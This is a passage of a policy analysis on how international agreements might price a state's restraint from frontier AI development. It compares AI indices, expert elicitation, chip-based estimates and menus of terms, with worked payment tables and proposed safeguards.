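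## Where an index could enter a price for restraint

How hard a government would work on its score depends on how much the score affects its payment, which depends on how the score is used to set the price. The score could replace the odds of reaching the frontier in the price formula, sort states into payment bands, or serve as background while the odds come from another source.

### One price worked through

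Suppose reaching the frontier is worth $50 billion to the United Kingdom. Only the odds of getting there vary in the table.

| Source of the British odds | Odds | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 1% | $0.5 billion |
| Assumed | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| British notable models in 2025 divided by American ones (1 ÷ 59) | 1.7% | $0.8 billion |
| British Stanford score for 2024 divided by the American one (16.64 ÷ 78.60) | 21.2% | $10.6 billion |
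| British Stanford score for 2023 divided by the American one (27.21 ÷ 70.06) | 38.8% | $19.4 billion |

The last two rows treat the American score as a 100% chance of reaching the frontier and scale the British score to match. Nothing in Stanford's method justifies reading 39% of the American score as a 39% chance, though the mistake is tempting because the United States has reached the frontier. That reading would give Britain alone $19.4 billion, more than the $17 billion it would cost to pay all 34 countries below Stanford's top two at odds of 1%. A year later the same mistake gives little more than half as much, mostly because Stanford changed its method. The ratio of notable models isn't a probability either, and it is close to the assumed odds only by coincidence.

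### Errors that matter when the odds are small

If reaching the frontier is worth $50 billion to a state, each percentage point of its chance is worth $0.5 billion. An error of one point changes the price of restraint by less than 2% for a state with a 60% chance, but doubles it or reduces it to zero for a state with a 1% chance.

Errors that add a fixed amount to a state's odds therefore distort its price far more than proportional errors do. If a state's true odds are 2%, its price is $1 billion. An estimate that is off by a fifth in either direction gives a price of $0.8 billion or $1.2 billion, but one that adds five percentage points for things irrelevant to frontier models gives $3.5 billion. Composite indices add points in this way, because nearly every country scores some for internet speed, hiring rates or a strategy document. Governments would probably argue about the weights, but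 for most of them it matters more what score corresponds to no chance at all.

A state's fear of its rivals lowers the price it would accept, and this fear also matters more when its odds are low. A state with odds of 2% and a V of $50 billion would accept a price of zero once failing to reach the frontier outside the agreement would leave it about $1 billion worse off than signing. With odds of 60%, that loss would have to reach $75 billion. So for most states, a modest fear of being left behind can outweigh the whole value of their chance, and no AI index measures that fear.

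An error in V matters less. If everyone uses the same V, doubling it doubles every price but doesn't change the ratios between states' prices.

### Putting the score into the formula

Parties that want to use the scores directly could agree on a total payment and divide it in proportion to the scores, much as the IMF's quota formula uses members' shares of world totals. They would not have to treat the scores as probabilities or estimate p, and an inflated score could not raise the total bill.

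The table divides $10 billion between three states in this way, using two Stanford releases. The 2024 scores come from Outlook Business.

| Country | Payment on 2023 scores (November 2024 release) | Payment on 2024 scores (November 2025 release) |
|---|---|---|
| India | $3.5 billion | $3.9 billion |
| South Korea | $2.8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| United Kingdom | $3.7 billion | $3.0 billion |

Britain's payment falls by $0.7 billion between the two releases. The more serious problem is that the payments are too similar. The largest is never more than a third above the smallest, because the points all three states collect for general AI activity obscure the differences between them. Their real odds of reaching the frontier could easily differ by a factor of five or ten. South Korea gets the least on the 2023 scores, although it produced eight notable models in 2025 to Britain's one.

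Dividing a fixed sum also does not guarantee that any state will sign. Each state compares its payment with its own p × V, and its share may fall well below that even when the total is generous.

The other careful version fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The record doesn't establish how steep the curve should be, so the parties would have to negotiate its steepness, which would determine most of the price.

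### Sorting states into tiers

Setting payments by tier requires a less precise score, because a tier depends only on roughly where a state stands and most states are not close to a boundary. The consultancy BCG already sorts economies into tiers. As Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China* describes, BCG's 2026 assessment uses 33 indicators to place more than 75 economies in six categories. Eight economies had moved to a more advanced category since 2024 and about nine in ten had not, which makes the categories more stable than middle positions in rankings.

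BCG's categories would not work as payment bands, however. They combine readiness with exposure (how far AI could automate an economy's jobs), and the top category groups Canada and Singapore with the United States and China.

Tiers based on a capacity score can give states with nearly equal scores very different payments. If states with at least 20 Stanford points were treated as having a 5% chance and received $2.5 billion, while states below 20 were treated as having a 1% chance and received $0.5 billion, a state just below the cutoff would receive $2 billion less than one just above it.

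| Country | 2023, September 2024 release | 2023, November 2024 release | 2024, November 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 28.16: $2.5 billion | 25.54: $2.5 billion | 21.59: $2.5 billion |
| United Kingdom | 31.89: $2.5 billion | 27.21: $2.5 billion | 16.64: $0.5 billion |
| South Korea | 24.66: $2.5 billion | 20.48: $2.5 billion | 17.24: $0.5 billion |

In the middle column, South Korea is 0.48 points above the line. Losing half a point would cost it $2 billion, or four-fifths of its payment. A state at 19.9 would gain the same $2 billion by adding a tenth of a point, while a state at 25 would gain nothing by adding ten points. Tiers therefore give most states no reason to manipulate their scores, but they give a stronger one to the few states whose classification is most doubtful.

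Negotiators could replace the cliff with a payment that rises steadily from $0.5 billion at 18 points to $2.5 billion at 22. South Korea would then get about $1.7 billion for its 20.48 points, and a half-point difference would change the payment by only $0.25 billion. But its score fell by more than three points from each release to the next, so its payment would still have dropped from the top of the range to the bottom in two steps.

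A boundary between countries is safest where the gap in scores is wide. In Stanford's scores, the third-place country trailed China by 13 points for 2023 and 15 points for 2024, and in a Chinese institute's index the gap is 20.5 points. A line drawn below China stays in the same place under every method, but anyone could draw it from the list of leading models without an index.

Lower boundaries have no such support. Tortoise's index, now named after The Observer, the newspaper Tortoise bought in 2025, covers 93 countries. According to Taiwan News, its top ten are the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, which had been 20th in the 2024 edition. India ranks below Taiwan, which is 16th, but is third in Stanford's latest ranking. If a treaty put the ten highest-ranked states in one band, India's inclusion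 would depend on which publisher's index the treaty used.

Setting one price for a whole band creates another problem. If the agreement pays every state in a band as though it had a 2% chance of reaching the frontier, a state that believes its chance is 5% will refuse and one that believes its chance is 0.5% will accept, so the agreement attracts the states whose promises matter least.

### Keeping the score in the background

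The most modest role for an index is as one of the documents a panel consults. The panel estimates each state's odds of reaching the frontier from its chips, laboratories, staff and models, then uses the index scores to check its estimates for consistency. If it gives South Korea five times Singapore's odds while Tortoise ranks Singapore higher, it has to write down why. Here the reason is easy to find, since Tortoise gives credit for capacity relative to population. In another case, the comparison might reveal something the panel had forgotten.

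Most of the objections to the other two uses don't apply to this one. No payment changes when Stanford revises a weight, and no government gains much from publishing a strategy. But the total adds very little once the panel has the underlying figures. A panel that wants to know about computing power should look at the computing figures directly, because looking at the total as well would count them twice, mixed with social media sentiment and degree courses.

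Seeing an index score may also bias the panel's estimates towards it. A panel member who has just read that Britain has 39% of the American score may find an estimate of 5% too low, although the score is no reason to think so. The panel could avoid much of this bias by recording its estimates before looking at the index.

### A neutral number as a place to settle

Even if all this is true, there is a serious argument for using an index. Suppose a state would accept any payment above $0.5 billion and the payers would go as high as $2.5 billion. Every figure in between is better for both sides than no deal, but each side fears that moving first will look like weakness. A published number that neither side chose gives them a figure to settle on, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. The number doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it is conspicuous and falls within the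 range both sides can accept.

The index scores do badly on both conditions. The ratio of British to American scores produces $19.4 billion or $10.6 billion, far outside the range in this example. No single number is conspicuous either, since publishers have added more indices to the nine projects in Puerta Pereira's survey. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which compiles its index with Peking University, gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49 (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). Stanford's latest scores are 78.60 and 36.95. The American scores are almost identical, but China has 77% of the American score in one index and 47% in the other. If those shares are read as odds at a V of $50 billion, China's price is $38.6 billion or $23.5 billion.

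The two publishers disagree about whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. The Chinese institute puts it at 22.02 points for 2023, 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025. The lead grew in Stanford's releases, though the change of method may explain part of that. Each government could cite a reputable institution in its own country. If they agreed to average the two indices, every other state would have a reason to sponsor an index.

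States can agree on a simple rule more easily than on a composite score. When IMF members could not agree on new quota shares in 2023, they settled on the same percentage increase for everyone. A flat payment to every state without a frontier developer would be crude, but it would be easy to explain, and no state could increase its payment by relabelling degree courses as AI courses.

### The OECD's index and official backing

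The neutrality problem looks easier to solve if governments build the index themselves. The OECD's *AI Index*, an early project page, describes a plan for an index that would be "authoritative", with "a government-endorsed methodology" and widespread support from experts and statistical bodies.

That index now exists. The OECD.AI Index went live with data last updated on 19 February 2026, the day the OECD (2026) announced its technical paper. It has 28 indicators specific to AI, grouped under five policy recommendations that governments adopted as part of the OECD's AI principles:

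- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive environment that enables AI
- shaping governance and policy that work across borders
- building people's skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
- cooperating internationally on trustworthy AI

The paper gives results for 2023 and 2024, with robustness and sensitivity checks, according to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts. Officials have started to use the index. The OECD lists a March 2026 speech in which Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, drew on its component scores, which run from 0 to 1.

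It is less clear whether governments have endorsed the method. The expert group met eight times over two years, and the OECD presented the method and results five times to the working party where governments discuss AI policy. Those presentations do not amount to approval, and the OECD no longer describes the method as government-endorsed. The OECD published the technical paper under the responsibility of its secretary-general, with the usual notice that the paper's opinions do not necessarily reflect official views.

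The OECD also rules out much of what a price would need. It does not intend the index as a country ranking or an absolute measure of how far a country has carried out the recommendations, and it warns readers to treat year-to-year changes with care because the indicators may change. The index covers only OECD members, which leaves out China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The OECD plans to add members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, and other countries that have adopted OECD principles, but China was in neither category when the index came out.

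If all of this changed and every negotiating government, including China, formally approved the method, that would help with the last of the six tests, acceptance by both sides. It might also improve the data, since governments can require companies to report figures that a university has to buy. But the index would still measure the wrong thing. A state would gain points for cooperating internationally on trustworthy AI, so one that had already shown restraint could look as though it deserved more for restraining itself again.

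Approving an indicator for one purpose doesn't mean approving it for another. Delegates who accepted one as a guide to labour policy would judge it very differently if it could cost their treasury a billion dollars. IMF members approved their quota formula but still negotiate their actual quotas. Official status also doesn't guarantee reliability, since the World Bank discontinued its own Doing Business ranking over data irregularities.

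Official work would be more valuable if it focused on the measurements underlying the indices. Negotiators would benefit from an agreed definition of an AI data centre, a common way of counting chips and a procedure for settling disputes about both, whatever they thought of composite indices.

### Other ways to estimate the odds

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests treating the most important nations as rational actors with quantifiable beliefs about things such as their likelihood of reaching a given level of AI before the others. Negotiators who did that would be asking for probabilities directly, but it would be difficult to get honest and informed ones.

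In an expert elicitation, specialists each give a probability in private, read one another's reasons and revise their estimates, which an organiser then combines. The combining rule matters a lot when the odds are small. Suppose five experts put a state's chance at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

| Rule for combining | Combined odds | Price at V = $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | $0.5 billion |
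| Geometric average | 1.4% | $0.7 billion |
| Ordinary average | 5.3% | $2.7 billion |

The most confident expert's estimate accounts for three-quarters of the ordinary average, so a government that could nominate one expert could strongly influence the result. Negotiators should agree on how to combine the estimates before anyone gives one. Organisers can test experts on related questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but skill at predicting chip shipments, for example, may not carry over to the estimates negotiators need.

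Forecasting panels take that test further by having members answer many questions and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over many questions, forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

The Brier score barely penalizes the errors that matter here. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 5% has an expected score only 0.0016 worse than a forecast of 1%, on a scale from 0 to 1, but it makes the price five times as high. Ruling out a shared chance of 5% by the statistical method used earlier would take 59 independent failures in a row.

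A panel may also be asked a question that never resolves. "Will a South Korean developer reach the frontier by 2030 if there is no agreement?" can be scored only if the talks fail. Talks may fail because some state thinks it is close to the frontier, so the scored cases would be unusual ones. Organisers could instead ask about nearer events, such as whether a South Korean developer will, by the end of next year, release a model no more than 12 months behind the best, and score those forecasts while the talks continue. The scores would show whether the panel forecasts well at short range.

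One advantage of verified computing capacity is that an international agreement might produce the data anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, whose members would have to track their most advanced chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, adds that tracking the location of all AI chips early could make a secret data centre much less likely. The resulting chip counts could also help set a price for restraint.

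Treating a state's relative computing capacity as its chance of reaching the frontier fails for China, the best-documented case. China has about 14% of American AI computing capacity. Reading that as a 14% chance, with a V of $50 billion, would price Chinese restraint at $7 billion, which seems too low given that Chinese models are already only about half a year behind. Capacity works better as a filter. A state without access to enough chips for a large training run, and with no prospect of getting them, probably has odds close to zero, whatever its score for AI policy. The filter would need to account for rented chips and distillation.

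### Letting states choose their terms

All of these methods estimate from outside a state's odds of reaching the frontier, but its government knows things about its own laboratories that no panel does. Asking the government for its odds won't work if it gets paid for a high answer. Offering it a choice of terms might work, because its choice would reveal some of what it knows.

Suppose the payers face two states, one with a 1% chance of reaching the frontier and the other with a 5% chance, and cannot tell which is which. V is $50 billion for both, so a permanent halt costs the first state $0.5 billion and the second $2.5 billion. Suppose also that a temporary halt, after which a state may resume, costs 40% as much. The payers offer $1.5 billion for a permanent halt or $1.1 billion for a temporary one.

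| State's odds | Net gain from the permanent halt | Net gain from the temporary halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 5% | −$1.0 billion | $0.1 billion |

The weaker state chooses the permanent halt and the stronger one the temporary halt, so the payers learn each state's odds of reaching the frontier without consulting an index. They spend $2.6 billion, compared with the $5 billion they would have spent buying permanent halts from both states without knowing which was weaker.

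The drawback of this saving is that the state with the better chance keeps the right to resume. If the purpose is to keep frontier AI from being built, that is the wrong state to leave with this right, and the payers may prefer to spend the $5 billion. The weaker state also gets three times what its restraint costs it, because the payers have to keep it from pretending to be the stronger one. The payers need a rough idea of the possible odds to design the menu, and a small error in the 40% figure could lead both states to choose the same option. Rival states would also watch the choices, so a government might pick the permanent halt to look harmless or the temporary one to keep others worried.

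### What published proposals offer

Proposals for AI agreements mostly offer access instead of money, which avoids having to set an amount. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced chips, and could reconsider if a state came into compliance. Because a state either qualifies or doesn't, nobody has to estimate its chance of reaching the AI frontier.

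*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a scheme from Trager and others in which an International Artificial Intelligence Organization would certify that states meet common standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Access to large markets would encourage states to join, and this incentive grows with the number of large economies that take part. The review notes a suggestion that sharing AI resources may appeal to leading states too, because it could increase their share of the world market.

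*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers its draft text as an illustration, and many of the draft's numbers would need further study before anyone adopted them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats global benefit sharing as an open research question.

None of these proposals, when discussing inducements, names a country index or gives a method for deciding how much each state should receive, though the literature is scattered and a less prominent proposal may do so. Offering access also mostly postpones the problem. If a rule lets members buy chips, it must soon also set how many each may buy, and a state with good odds of reaching the frontier itself will want more than one that never had a real chance. A measure of readiness to adopt AI, such as the IMF's, would at least be relevant to dividing access to foreign models and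 chips for ordinary use.

### Safeguards if negotiators use a score anyway

Governments may still write an index score into an agreement, perhaps because the index is the only source both sides have read. Some precautions would limit the damage.

- Freeze the method and the data along with the base year. The Swiss business school IMD shows why. The Korea Times' *Korea climbs 8 spots to rank 10th in global digital, AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that IMD added measures of AI adoption, governance and ethics to its digital ranking in November 2026 and recalculated past rankings back to 2022. A treaty that named only "the 2024 ranking" would now have two candidates. The base year should come before the first serious talk of payments, so that nobody can build data centres to raise it.

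- Set a ceiling on each payment and on the total. A ceiling of $2.5 billion would cut Britain's misread price from $19.4 billion to $2.5 billion. At that point the ceiling is setting the price, and negotiators may as well argue about it openly.

- Publish an error range with every score, and pay two states the same if their ranges overlap. Most of the middle of Stanford's ranking would probably collapse into one group, which is an honest description of what the scores can tell apart.

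- Fix the revision dates in advance, limit how much a payment can change at each one, and leave past payments alone. The OECD updates its index every year, and a yearly revision would give governments a yearly reason to lobby.

- Name a substitute in case the publisher stops. Doing Business ended abruptly, and Tortoise's index changed its name within a few years.

- Leave out any indicator that a government can raise by issuing a document, and give an outside auditor the raw data for the rest.

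Freezing the base year makes it harder to keep the price fair over a long agreement. A state that signs with odds of 1% may watch chips become cheaper and methods spread until it believes its chance outside the agreement would be 5%. If V is $50 billion, the payment is then $2 billion less than the state believes that chance is worth. Negotiators could allow for this with payments that rise on a fixed schedule, whatever the index shows. They would then at least not have to measure each signatory's odds again after years in which none of them had tried to reach the frontier.
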